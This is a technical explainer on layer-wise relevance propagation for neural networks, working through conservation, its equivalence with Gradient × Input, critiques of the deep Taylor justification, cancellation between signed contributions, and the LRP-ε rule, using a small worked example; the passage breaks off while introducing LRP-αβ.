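# Layer-wise relevance propagation and how it fails with signed activations

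## What layer-wise relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network. It starts from the network's output for a particular input, such as the score for "cat" on one photograph, and works backward through the layers until every pixel has a positive or negative share of that score. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They tried it on handwritten digits and on a pretrained 15-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers have since applied LRP beyond images. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses it to score the importance of each variable in the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable toy model of chaotic convection.

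### Attribution

LRP is one of dozens of feature-attribution methods. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe these methods as taking a model f and an input x with d features, and returning d numbers that distribute credit or blame for the prediction f(x) among the features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from interpretability, by which they mean how far a person can predict or audit a model from its structure, and from causal analysis, the study of how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature.

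In a linear model, the attribution to each input is its weight times its value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a savings model in which the capital after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, for two investments x1 and x2. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, give the return on one more unit of each investment, while the attributions give how much each investment contributes to the total. If someone puts 100 into the first and 1 into the second, the first contributes 105 of the final 115. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that these products add up to the output (apart from any constant term) and depend on the input as well as on the model. A positive product supports the prediction, and a negative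 one counts against it.

Each neuron in a deep network computes a sum with one term per input, although the network's output as a whole is not such a sum. LRP therefore applies the attribution method for linear models to each neuron, one layer at a time.

### The parts of a network

A neuron i holds a number x_i, its activation. A weight w_ij connects it to neuron j in the next layer, and the product z_ij = x_i·w_ij is its contribution to that neuron. The pre-activation z_j is the sum of all contributions to neuron j plus a constant b_j, called the bias. An activation function g turns z_j into the activation x_j = g(z_j). The simplest common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

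Current networks also contain other parts. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that gives small negative outputs for some negative inputs. A normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard size, usually after subtracting their mean. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Attention, the central mechanism in language models, builds a new representation of each word as a weighted average over other words, with weights that the network computes from the words themselves.

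### The basic rule

Bach and colleagues set the relevance of the output neuron to f(x), the value under explanation. (For a classifier this is normally the raw score, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities.) They then split the relevance R_j of each neuron among the neurons that feed it. Neuron i supplied z_ij out of a total of z_j, so it gets that fraction of R_j:

R_i←j = R_j · z_ij / z_j

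They call this quantity a message. A neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, and its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from all of them:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Researchers now call this rule LRP-0 to distinguish it from variants that enlarge the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions differently. The rule does not include the activation function g. As Bach and colleagues note, once R_j has a value, the split depends only on the contributions to z_j, and g matters only through its effect on x_j and hence on R_j. The rule therefore does not require a differentiable activation function.

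The rule's main selling point is conservation, which means that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. For a layer without biases the proof takes one line. Sum the relevances of the lower layer and swap the order of the two sums:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j R_j · z_ij / z_j = Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i z_ij) / z_j = Σ_j R_j

The last step holds because, without a bias, the contributions to neuron j add up to z_j. With a bias, a fraction b_j / z_j of R_j drops out of the sum. The proof also needs z_j to be nonzero, but a ReLU neuron with z_j ≤ 0 has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and has no relevance to split. Without biases, the total relevance is therefore the same in adjacent layers, which is called local conservation. Applying this to every layer in turn gives global conservation, which means that the relevances of the inputs add up to f(x).

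### One network in full

Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output, with no biases:

- h1 = ReLU(3x1 − 2x2)
- h2 = ReLU(−2x1 + 3x2)
- f = 3h1 − 2.9h2

At x = (1, 1) both hidden neurons have the value 1 and the output is 3 − 2.9 = 0.1.

The output neuron starts with relevance 0.1. The contributions to it are 3 and −2.9, so h1 gets 0.1 · 3 / 0.1 = 3 and h2 gets 0.1 · (−2.9) / 0.1 = −2.9. These add up to 0.1, as they should.

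One layer down, the contributions to h1 are 3 from x1 and −2 from x2, with a pre-activation of 1. Its relevance of 3 therefore splits into 9 for x1 and −6 for x2. The contributions to h2 are −2 from x1 and 3 from x2, again with a pre-activation of 1, and its relevance of −2.9 splits into 5.8 for x1 and −8.7 for x2. Adding the messages gives

- R(x1) = 9 + 5.8 = 14.8
- R(x2) = −6 − 8.7 = −14.7

and the sum is still 0.1.

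The input x1 contributes negatively to h2, and h2 contributes negatively to the output, so x1 gets positive relevance along that path too, which explains the 5.8. Bach and colleagues describe this sign switch as a property of the rule, under which a message has the opposite sign to R_j whenever the contribution has the opposite sign to the sum it belongs to.

Matrices can express the same calculation compactly. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) defines a method as relevance-conserving if every column of its attribution matrix sums to 1. If each column here lists the fractions z_ij / z_j for one neuron, the column for the output is (30, −29), the column for h1 is (3, −2) and the column for h2 is (−2, 3). All three sum to 1. The condition doesn't limit the size of individual entries, so an output of 0.1 can be split into shares of nearly 15 and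 −15.

### Multipliers and the gradient

Dividing a neuron's relevance by its activation shows what LRP-0 is doing. Write R_j = x_j·c_j and call c_j the multiplier of neuron j. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, used multipliers of this kind for their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input. Substituting R_j = x_j·c_j into LRP-0 gives

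R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j) · x_j·c_j = x_i · Σ_j w_ij · (x_j / z_j) · c_j

and dividing by x_i leaves a recursion for the multipliers alone:

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · (x_j / z_j) · c_j

It starts from c = 1 at the output, because the output's relevance equals its value. Now compare the chain rule, by which software computes derivatives:

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j w_ij · g′(z_j) · ∂f/∂x_j

This also starts from 1 at the output. The two recursions differ only in one factor, x_j / z_j in the first and the slope g′(z_j) in the second. For an active ReLU neuron x_j equals z_j, so the ratio is 1, and so is the slope. For an inactive one the activation is 0, so the ratio is 0, and so is the slope. In a ReLU network the recursions are therefore identical, every multiplier is a derivative, and

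R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The right-hand side is an older, simpler attribution method called Gradient × Input. The equation holds in the worked network, where both hidden neurons are active near (1, 1) and f simplifies to 14.8x1 − 14.7x2. The coefficients are the derivatives, and because both inputs equal 1, they are also the relevances.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equivalence of LRP-0 and Gradient × Input in 2016 by showing that the activations of intermediate layers cancel out of the product of fractions. In 2017 Ancona and colleagues derived it as a special case of a more general result. They showed that for any activation function, the rule amounts to multiplying the input by a modified derivative in which the ratio g(z)/z replaces the slope at each nonlinearity. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases. Shrikumar and colleagues' proof also covers networks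 with biases, provided that the denominator z_j includes the bias. The two methods then still agree, but their scores no longer have to sum to the output.

This result weakens part of the original case for LRP. Bach and colleagues had argued that derivatives at the input were not useful for their purpose, partly because a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there. In a ReLU network without biases, the two are directly related. Multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation, and hence the output, by the same number. For any function that scales like this, Euler's theorem gives f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which is global conservation derived without reference to layers. Their wider claim, that LRP is more general than a gradient, still holds for other rules and other activation functions.

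The equivalence is also useful in practice. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) repeats the derivation for linear layers and notes that the gradient form has the advantage of containing no fraction, so no near-zero denominator needs stabilising. Ancona and colleagues implemented their version in TensorFlow by replacing the activation function's derivative with a five-line function. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends the idea to networks of any design by passing relevance along the graph of operations that software like TensorFlow already records to compute gradients.

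Multiplying by x_i also means that the rule measures each input by its distance from zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* refers to this as an implicit zero reference. However, an input's relevance can differ from the effect of setting that input to zero. In the worked network, replacing x1 with 0 switches h1 off, raises h2 to 3 and takes the output from 0.1 to −8.7. The output drops by 8.8, but LRP-0 assigns x1 a relevance of 14.8. Replacing x2 with 0 instead raises the output to 9, so the removal effect is −8.9, compared with a relevance of −14.7. For x1, the difference arises because the output's slope is 14.8 only until x1 falls to 2/3, where h1 reaches zero. Below that point the slope is 5.8.

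### What conservation leaves open

A rule can conserve relevance and still assign the wrong shares, as Bach and colleagues warned in the paper that introduced the property. In their counterexample, they divide a linear classifier's output among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to f(x), so the rule conserves relevance, but every share has the same sign as the output. If the classifier detects a cat, every input then counts as evidence for a cat, including inputs whose terms lowered the score.

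The same year Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, gave two examples that are cruder still. One spreads f(x) evenly over all the pixels, and the other gives the whole of it to the first pixel. Applied to the worked network, all of these conserve the output:

| Way of sharing f = 0.1 | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
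| LRP-0 | 14.8 | −14.7 | 0.1 |
| By absolute size, layer by layer | 0.0502 | 0.0498 | 0.1 |
| Evenly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Everything to the first input | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Sharing evenly ignores the network. Sharing by absolute size uses the weights but gives almost the same answer, and it hides that x1 and x2 pull the output in opposite directions. Requiring shares to be non-negative does not help. Montavon and colleagues call an attribution consistent if it is both conservative and non-negative. They intended this standard for functions whose output is never negative. Here the bottom three rows would meet it and LRP-0 would not.

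None of this contradicts the definition of LRP, which Bach and colleagues gave as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm. A neuron's relevance must equal both the sum of the messages it receives and the sum of the messages it sends to the layer below. Any scheme that satisfies both constraints counts as LRP, and Bach and colleagues say that algorithms with different results may qualify. They suggest one further constraint, that when a neuron's relevance and total are both positive, a larger positive contribution should never receive less relevance than a smaller positive one. Sharing by absolute size also satisfies this constraint, which compares only positive contributions. Requiring the sign switch would rule out sharing by absolute size, but Bach and colleagues chose not to require it.

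So the case for any particular rule has to come from somewhere other than conservation.

### The Taylor justification and its critics

Montavon and colleagues tried to supply that case in 2015. They observed that researchers had chosen between LRP rules mainly by heuristics, and they looked for a derivation from the Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a point from its value and slope there. Their starting idea is to pick a root point x̃, an input similar to x for which f(x̃) = 0. In their illustration x is a photograph of a building and x̃ is the same photograph with the building blurred out. To first order, the output is then a sum with one term per input:

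f(x) ≈ Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at x̃

Each term of the Taylor expansion serves as the relevance of one input. Good root points are hard to find for a whole network, so deep Taylor decomposition works layer by layer. It expands each neuron's relevance separately, as a function of the activations in the layer below, around a root point for that function. To make this tractable, it models the relevance of neuron j as R_j = x_j·c_j and treats c_j as a constant.

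Different root points yield different rules. Choosing the nearest root, with no restriction on the inputs, gives a rule that shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Restricting the search to non-negative activations gives the z+ rule, which keeps only positive contributions. Samek and colleagues obtain LRP-0 by moving the root point toward the origin. They say this root is far from the actual data and likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. They advise using LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image network.

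In the worked network, the relevances depend heavily on the choice of expansion point, even for a single expansion of the whole function. Expanding f around (δ, δ) and letting δ shrink to zero gives (14.8, −14.7), the LRP-0 answer. The nearest root to (1, 1) is roughly (0.9966, 1.0034). The derivatives there are exactly the same, but the differences x_i − x̃_i are tiny and have opposite signs, so the relevances are about (0.0503, 0.0497). Both expansions are mathematically sound and conserve the output.

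Sixt and Landgraf (2022) based a general objection on this freedom in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions within which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, and Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region from which the root point can be chosen. If the root points stay constant under small changes of the input, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by x − x̃, which is again Gradient × Input when the root is zero. If the root points move with the input, their derivatives also enter the formula. Since the theory barely restricts how they move, a suitable choice can justify any explanation.

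Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function would remove the boundaries between regions, but Sixt and Landgraf showed that each layer then adds another order of derivative, up to order n for a network of n layers. They write that no one knows how such long chains of derivatives behave.

Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the published rules satisfy the theory. They built a ReLU network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and worked out the implied root points for 1,000 random inputs. They then compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input, because two points in the same region must have the same gradient. None of the rules they tried gave matching gradients for all its roots. For LRP-γ, a rule that favours positive weights, 38.7% of the roots matched, and about 14% of all its roots produced the same output as the original input, so they could hardly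 account for that output. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, as they say, but this network was tiny and untrained, so the result gives little idea of how often the assumption fails in a trained model. They expect deeper networks to do worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

I think the fair reading is narrower than "LRP is wrong".

The objection applies to the Taylor justification but not to the arithmetic, because neither the one-line proof of conservation nor the equivalence with Gradient × Input uses root points. Some recent work also avoids root points. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* derives LRP as a modified chain rule along the edges of the network, much as Ancona and colleagues did in 2017. Sarpong and Commey treat the conservation rule as a modelling choice, one of five kinds of choice that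 distinguish attribution methods, and ask authors to report it alongside any heatmap.

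## Cancellation between positive and negative contributions

Conservation fixes only the sum of the relevances in a layer. If relevances could never be negative, this would also prevent any single relevance from exceeding the whole output. Signed relevances can be arbitrarily large, because positive and negative values can cancel in the sum.

The two-layer network from the previous section has these relevances at x = (1, 1):

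| Layer | Relevances | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hidden | 3, −2.9 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Input | 14.8, −14.7 | 0.1 | 29.5 |

The sum of the relevances' absolute values grows 59-fold in the first step and 5-fold in the second, while the signed sum stays the same.

### The cancellation ratio

The growth comes from neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The cancellation ratio of neuron j measures how nearly:

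κ_j = Σ_i |z_ij| / |Σ_i z_ij|

One measure of cancellation is the sum of the contributions' absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum. This ratio is 1 when all the contributions have the same sign, and it has no upper limit. If a network's output neuron has contributions of 3 and −2.9, its ratio is 5.9 / 0.1 = 59. If each hidden neuron has contributions of 3 and −2, each has a ratio of 5 / 1 = 5.

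LRP-0 gives neuron i the fraction z_ij / z_j of R_j. Without a bias, the sizes of these fractions add up to κ_j, so neuron j sends out messages with a total size of |R_j|·κ_j. Each neuron in the layer below then adds up the messages it receives, and the size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes. Therefore

Σ_i |R_i| ≤ Σ_j |R_j| · κ_j

With a bias, the same argument works if |z_j| replaces the denominator of κ_j. Repeating the step for every layer multiplies the ratios. If K_l is the largest ratio in layer l, the absolute sum at the inputs is at most

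|f(x)| · K_1 · K_2 · … · K_L

For the worked network this comes to 0.1 · 5 · 59 = 29.5, which is exactly what the inputs hold.

The network reaches its bound because both messages to x1 are positive and both messages to x2 are negative. Flipping the sign of one output weight gives f = 3h1 + 2.9h2, whose output is 5.9. Now x1 receives messages of 9 and −5.8, which sum to 3.2, and x2 receives −6 and 8.7, which sum to 2.7. The absolute sum at the inputs is 5.9, the same as the output, although both hidden neurons still have a cancellation ratio of 5 and the bound is still 29.5.

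In a wide, deep network, the bound can be far larger than the actual growth. Suppose a neuron has 100 contributions of equal size with random signs. Their signed sum is typically about 10 times the size of one contribution, so the cancellation ratio is around 10, and ten layers of such neurons give a bound of 10 billion times the output. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analysed untrained ReLU networks with random weights. They proved that with a standard scaling of the weights, the gradient at a neuron has the same variance regardless of how many layers separate it from the output. The same scaling keeps the activations at a steady size. Since LRP-0 relevance in a ReLU network is activation times gradient, the absolute sum in such a network should jump once, at the output neuron, and then stay roughly level across hidden layers of equal width.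 The bound is much larger because it counts every message at its full size, while most messages in a random network cancel when they arrive.

So a high cancellation ratio allows growth but doesn't guarantee it. Descriptions of unstable relevance often confuse cancellation with three other effects: dividing by a small pre-activation, reversing signs when a pre-activation is negative, and dividing the finished relevances by the output.

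### Dividing by a small pre-activation

Bach and colleagues noted a drawback of their basic rule, which is that messages can take unbounded values when z_j is small. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022) also warns that relevance scores can become infinitely large. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives near-zero sums as the reason for adding a small constant to the denominator.

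The warning is correct if R_j stays fixed while z_j shrinks. Under LRP-0 in a ReLU network, R_j shrinks too. The multiplier recursion gives R_j = x_j·c_j, and an active ReLU neuron has x_j = z_j, so the message is

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · z_j · c_j = z_ij · c_j

and z_j has dropped out.

Changing the worked network's input to x = (1, 1.499) lowers the pre-activation of h1 from 1 to 0.002 and raises its cancellation ratio from 5 to 2,999. But its relevance also falls, from 3 to 0.006, so the message to x1 is still 3 / 0.002 · 0.006 = 9. The fraction is undefined when the pre-activation is exactly zero, so *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) proves conservation only on the assumption that z_j is nonzero for every neuron with relevance to pass on. ReLU networks under LRP-0 meet this assumption automatically.

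The weights and activations set the sizes of the relevances, and a small output only makes them look large by comparison. At x = (1, 0.8), the worked network's output is 3.04, about 30 times its output at (1, 1), but x1 still has a relevance of 14.8.

There are several situations in which the small factor does not cancel:

- The denominator leaves out the bias. Take contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a bias of 0.5. The activation is 0.51, but the contributions alone sum to 0.01, so dividing by that sum inflates every message by a factor of 51.
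- The activation function isn't zero at zero. A sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, has a value of about 0.5 there. At z_j = 0.01 the factor x_j / z_j is about 50.
- The rule in the layer above ignores activations. Sharing by squared weights, one of the rules that Montavon and colleagues derived, can give substantial relevance to a neuron that is barely active. If the layer below uses LRP-0, it then divides this relevance by a tiny z_j.
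- The backward pass starts from some value other than the raw output, such as 1.

### Shattered gradients

A small pre-activation in a ReLU network still matters because the neuron is close to switching off. In the worked network, h1 switches off at x2 = 1.5. As x2 rises from 1.499 to 1.501, the relevance of x1 stays bounded but drops abruptly from 14.8 to 5.8, because the message of 9 through h1 disappears. The output barely changes, from −7.235 to −7.259.

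Deep networks have many of these jumps. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth, and that the gradient changes much faster than the prediction. Explanations based on the gradient are therefore noisy.

Balduzzi and colleagues examined gradient noise directly in 2017. They built networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled Brownian motion, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

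Balduzzi and colleagues explain the falling correlation between the gradients for two inputs by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output whose neurons are all active, and each path adds the product of its weights. Two inputs share a path only if every neuron on it is active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. Each layer then halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other, so the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. After ten layers it is about 0.001.

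Residual connections slow this decay. Without normalisation, the correlation in a residual network falls as (3/4)^L. With batch normalisation, which standardises activations across a batch of examples, it falls only as 1/√L. If the network also multiplies each layer's addition by 0.1, the predicted correlation for a 100-layer network is 0.7.

All of this describes untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering, so 1/2^L is a poor estimate for a trained classifier. They called the effect of shattering on training an open problem. They also assumed that a typical pair of inputs shares a quarter of the neurons, but two nearly identical photographs will share more.

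In a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input, so it is exactly as noisy. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes Gradient × Input as often suffering from numerical instability and gradient shattering, and presents LRP as an evolution of it that enforces conservation and prevents the instability. But LRP-0 can't prevent the instability in a ReLU network. Conservation can't be what prevents it either, because Gradient × Input also conserves relevance when there are no biases.

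Some versions of LRP are less sensitive to input noise. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) added random noise to inputs and measured how well the explanations before and after correlated. The plain gradient was the most vulnerable, Gradient × Input behaved much like it, and LRP was noticeably more resilient. The original network in this comparison used ReLU, so LRP-0 would have matched Gradient × Input, and the resilience must have come from a different LRP rule.

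### Reversed signs

When the pre-activation z_j is negative, every fraction z_ij / z_j has the opposite sign to its contribution z_ij, whether or not z_j is small. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, encountered this while explaining text classifiers. In their example, a neuron's contributions of −3, 2, 1 and −1 sum to −1, so the fractions are 3, −2, −1 and 1. If the neuron has positive relevance, the input with the most negative contribution gets the largest positive share. They consider this a distortion and propose a different denominator.

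Contributions of −3, 2, 1 and −1 sum to −1, so dividing each by the sum reverses its sign. Whether this distorts the explanation depends on the neuron's relevance, R_j. If the neuron is the output being explained and LRP starts from its raw value, R_j is also −1, and multiplying it by the fractions returns the original contributions. If it is a hidden ReLU neuron, its activation is zero, so it has no relevance to pass back.

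In networks with signed activations, a neuron can have a negative activation and positive relevance. Since R_j = x_j·c_j, its multiplier c_j must then be negative, so higher values of the neuron count against the output. The input that contributed −3 supports the output by lowering the neuron's value, so it should receive its positive share of relevance. This looks odd only to a reader who expects relevance to describe an input's effect on the neuron rather than on the output.

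The reversal is misleading when R_j and z_j have different signs for some other reason. For example, a sigmoid turns a score of −1 into 0.27. If LRP starts from 0.27, the four inputs receive 0.81, −0.54, −0.27 and 0.27, and the input that lowered the score the most appears as its strongest support. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze may have encountered this problem, since their method starts from the network's output and their formula for the output layer includes an activation function. LRP normally starts from the raw score, which avoids the problem.

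### Dividing by the output

Relevances are easier to compare when expressed as fractions of f(x), because they then add up to 1 for every input. But the fractions are useless when positive and negative relevances nearly cancel.

In the worked network, raising x2 from 1 to 1.02 takes the output from 0.1 to −0.194. The raw relevances hardly change:

| x2 | f | R(x1) | R(x2) | R(x1) / f | R(x2) / f |
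|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 14.8 | −14.7 | 148 | −147 |
| 1.02 | −0.194 | 14.8 | −14.994 | −76 | 77 |

The fractions halve in size and swap signs. Between the two rows, at x2 ≈ 1.0068, the output is zero and the fractions are undefined. Near this point they become very large, because the denominator approaches zero and the numerators don't. Starting the backward pass from 1 instead of f(x) gives the same fractions, so it doesn't fix the problem. In an average over many inputs, a few with outputs near zero can outweigh all the others.

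Dividing by the largest absolute relevance is safer. In the example, it gives (1, −0.993) before the change and (0.987, −1) after. Bach and colleagues scaled their heatmaps this way for an older, non-neural image classifier. They warned that scaling each image separately assumes that at least one class is present, and that if none is, the scaling can highlight what would otherwise pass as input noise. They suggested using one maximum for a whole set of images, which also preserves differences in magnitude between them.

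### Measurements in trained networks

Published evidence on cancellation in trained networks comes from heatmaps and, more recently, direct counts. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) traced positive and negative relevance through an image network separately. The same parts of an object received both high positive and high negative relevance. Most of this relevance cancelled, and the remainder could be positive at one location and negative at another nearby.

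In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) attribute similar patterns to small denominators. They argue that when the contributions to a neuron sum to nearly zero, LRP-0 amplifies the pixels around it both positively and negatively. They trained a network with three dense layers of 256, 128 and 10 neurons on MNIST handwritten digits, enlarged to 50 × 50 pixels and given an uneven grey background. The network reached 91% validation accuracy. They displayed the pixels that LRP-0 ranked in the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and judged the selection not very relevant. They called the result with VGG16, a much deeper network pretrained on photographs, "quite disappointing".

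The images show that LRP-0 gives poor heatmaps on these networks, but not why. Nyiri and Gibaru report no pre-activations or amplification factors for these examples. If the denominator included the bias, the small factor would cancel, and shattered gradients would be the more likely explanation. But their formula for LRP-0 includes the bias in the activation and omits it from the denominator, which is one of the cases where the small factor doesn't cancel. Their diagnosis may therefore apply to the formula they wrote down but not to LRP-0 as Bach and colleagues defined it. Repeating the experiment with the bias in the denominator would distinguish between the two explanations.

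In a second experiment, Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the most relevant pixels in images of digits, blackened the rest and measured the accuracy of a small convolutional network. Accuracy quickly passed 95% with LRP-0 and all the variants they tried, so even a noisy heatmap could be used to select enough pixels for the right answer. Accuracy fell for every method when between roughly 20% and 80% of pixels were kept. They take this as a sign that correct classification also depends on the pixels with negative relevance, which are added last.

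In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measured cancellation in ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on MNIST to over 95% accuracy. They split the contribution of each neuron in the first hidden layer to an output score into 128 parts, one for each connection to the second hidden layer, and separately into 16,384 parts, one for each path through the second and third. For each split, they divided the sum of the parts' absolute values by the absolute value of their sum. This has the same form as the cancellation ratio, but it compares the effects a neuron passes on instead of the contributions it receives. In LRP terms, it measures how far the messages cancel when a neuron adds them up.

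The analysis covered every combination of a digit class and an output score, which gave 12,400 cases with a nonzero contribution. The ratio was roughly three times as large over paths as over connections, and networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly identical distributions. Splitting a sum more finely can never lower this ratio, so the ratio over paths had to be at least as large as the ratio over connections, but it did not have to be three times as large.

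One neuron is often active, but on images of the digit 3 it contributes almost nothing to the score for "3" because the positive and negative contributions of the paths through it nearly cancel. These totals are similar in size to those when the neuron has a large net effect, such as on the score for "8" or "9". A relevance near zero can therefore be the sum of two strong, opposing effects, and a heatmap cannot distinguish this from a neuron that does nothing.

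Liu and colleagues found the same kind of balance in ViT-B/16, an image classifier built on attention. They looked at paths that pass through one of the 12 attention heads in both block 1 and block 5. For four object classes with 50 images each, the positive and negative contributions along these paths were similar in size, so their net effect was small. Most of the output came through paths that bypassed the heads in at least one of the two blocks.

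These figures measure LRP relevance only indirectly, because Liu and colleagues use a method based on Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Their baseline is a black image for the digit networks and the average ImageNet image for ViT-B/16. In a ReLU network without biases, no neuron switches on or off along the line from a black image, so the gradient is constant and the result equals LRP-0. PyTorch's standard layers include biases, so the match is probably only approximate for the digit networks. Liu and colleagues also averaged contributions over all images of a class before computing the ratio, so cancellation on a single image may be weaker or stronger.

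### Comparing relevance between layers

Total signed relevance can't be used to identify which layer of a network matters most, because conservation makes it equal in every layer. The sum of absolute relevance values does differ between layers, but it depends on how each layer happens to represent the computation.

Suppose the worked network has an extra layer that holds x2 and two copies of x1, called p and q. The formula for h1 now uses 103p − 100q in place of 3x1, and the formula for h2 uses −2p in place of −2x1. The network still computes the same function. At (1, 1), p has a relevance of 314.8, q has −300 and x2 has −14.7, so the absolute sum at the new layer is 629.5. At the input layer, the relevances of p and q add up to 14.8 for x1, and the absolute sum returns to 29.5. A plot of absolute relevance by layer would therefore show a large spike at the new layer, even though that layer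 only copies its inputs.

Dividing each layer's relevances by their absolute sum would flatten the spike, but it would also cut x2's share from 50% at the input to 2% in the new layer, although its relevance is −14.7 in both. Signed totals over matching groups of neurons are more consistent between layers. The relevances of the two copies add up to 14.8, the same as x1's.

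## Rules that limit cancellation, and what each gives up

If P_j is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j and N_j is the total size of the negative ones, then z_j = P_j − N_j when there is no bias. LRP-0 gives the inputs with positive contributions a total of P_j / z_j times the neuron's relevance, and those with negative contributions a total of −N_j / z_j times. For the output neuron of the worked network, P = 3 and N = 2.9, so these multiples are 30 and −29. Their absolute values add up to the cancellation ratio, 59.

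The common variants of LRP replace the two multiples with smaller ones and leave the proportions within each group unchanged. At x = (1, 1), where the output is 0.1, they give:

| Rule | Multiples at the output | R(x1) | R(x2) | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 30, −29 | 14.8 | −14.7 | 0.1 | 29.5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 15, −14.5 | 6.73 | −6.68 | 0.045 | 13.4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 4.41, −3.41 | 1.34 | −1.24 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
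| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2, −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| z+ | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Absolute values | 0.508, 0.492 | 0.0502 | 0.0498 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### LRP-ε

LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator:

R_i←j = R_j · z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))

Published formulas differ on the sign of ε. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) gives ε the sign of z_j, as here, while Nyiri and Gibaru always add a positive number. If z_j is −0.1, adding 0.1 makes the denominator zero.

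The messages from neuron j sum to a fraction |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) of its relevance, and the rest is lost. With ε = 0.1, the worked network's output neuron loses half its relevance and each hidden neuron loses one eleventh, so the inputs receive a total of 0.1 · 1/2 · 10/11 ≈ 0.045. ε is meant to absorb relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory, but the loss compounds across layers. If every pre-activation were 1, with ε still 0.1, only about 15% of the output would remain after twenty layers.

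When relevances are signed, the ε term can increase their total by removing some of the relevance. If two neurons have relevances of 3 and −2.9, and ε removes half of the −2.9 but almost none of the 3, the sum rises from 0.1 to about 1.55.

Under LRP-ε, the absolute sum can grow at neuron j by a factor of (P_j + N_j) / (|z_j| + ε). This factor is always less than the cancellation ratio, but it has no fixed limit because the contributions can be arbitrarily large compared with ε. In the worked network, the factor at the output falls from 59 to 29.5. Each input's relevance is its LRP-0 value divided by 2.2, so a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would look the same as under LRP-0.

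LRP-ε helps more with shattered gradients. In a ReLU network, it multiplies each active neuron's messages by z_j / (z_j + ε), which falls smoothly to zero as the neuron switches off. When x2 rises from 1.499 to 1.501, the relevance of x1 drops from 14.8 to 5.8 under LRP-0, but only from 5.67 to 5.50 under LRP-ε with ε = 0.1. The right value of ε depends on the layer, because 0.1 has little effect where pre-activations are in the hundreds but removes most of the relevance where they are around 0.01.

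### LRP-αβ

LRP-αβ fixes the two multiples in advance:

R_i←j = R_j · (α · z_ij⁺ / P_j − β · z_ij⁻ / N_j), with α − β = 1

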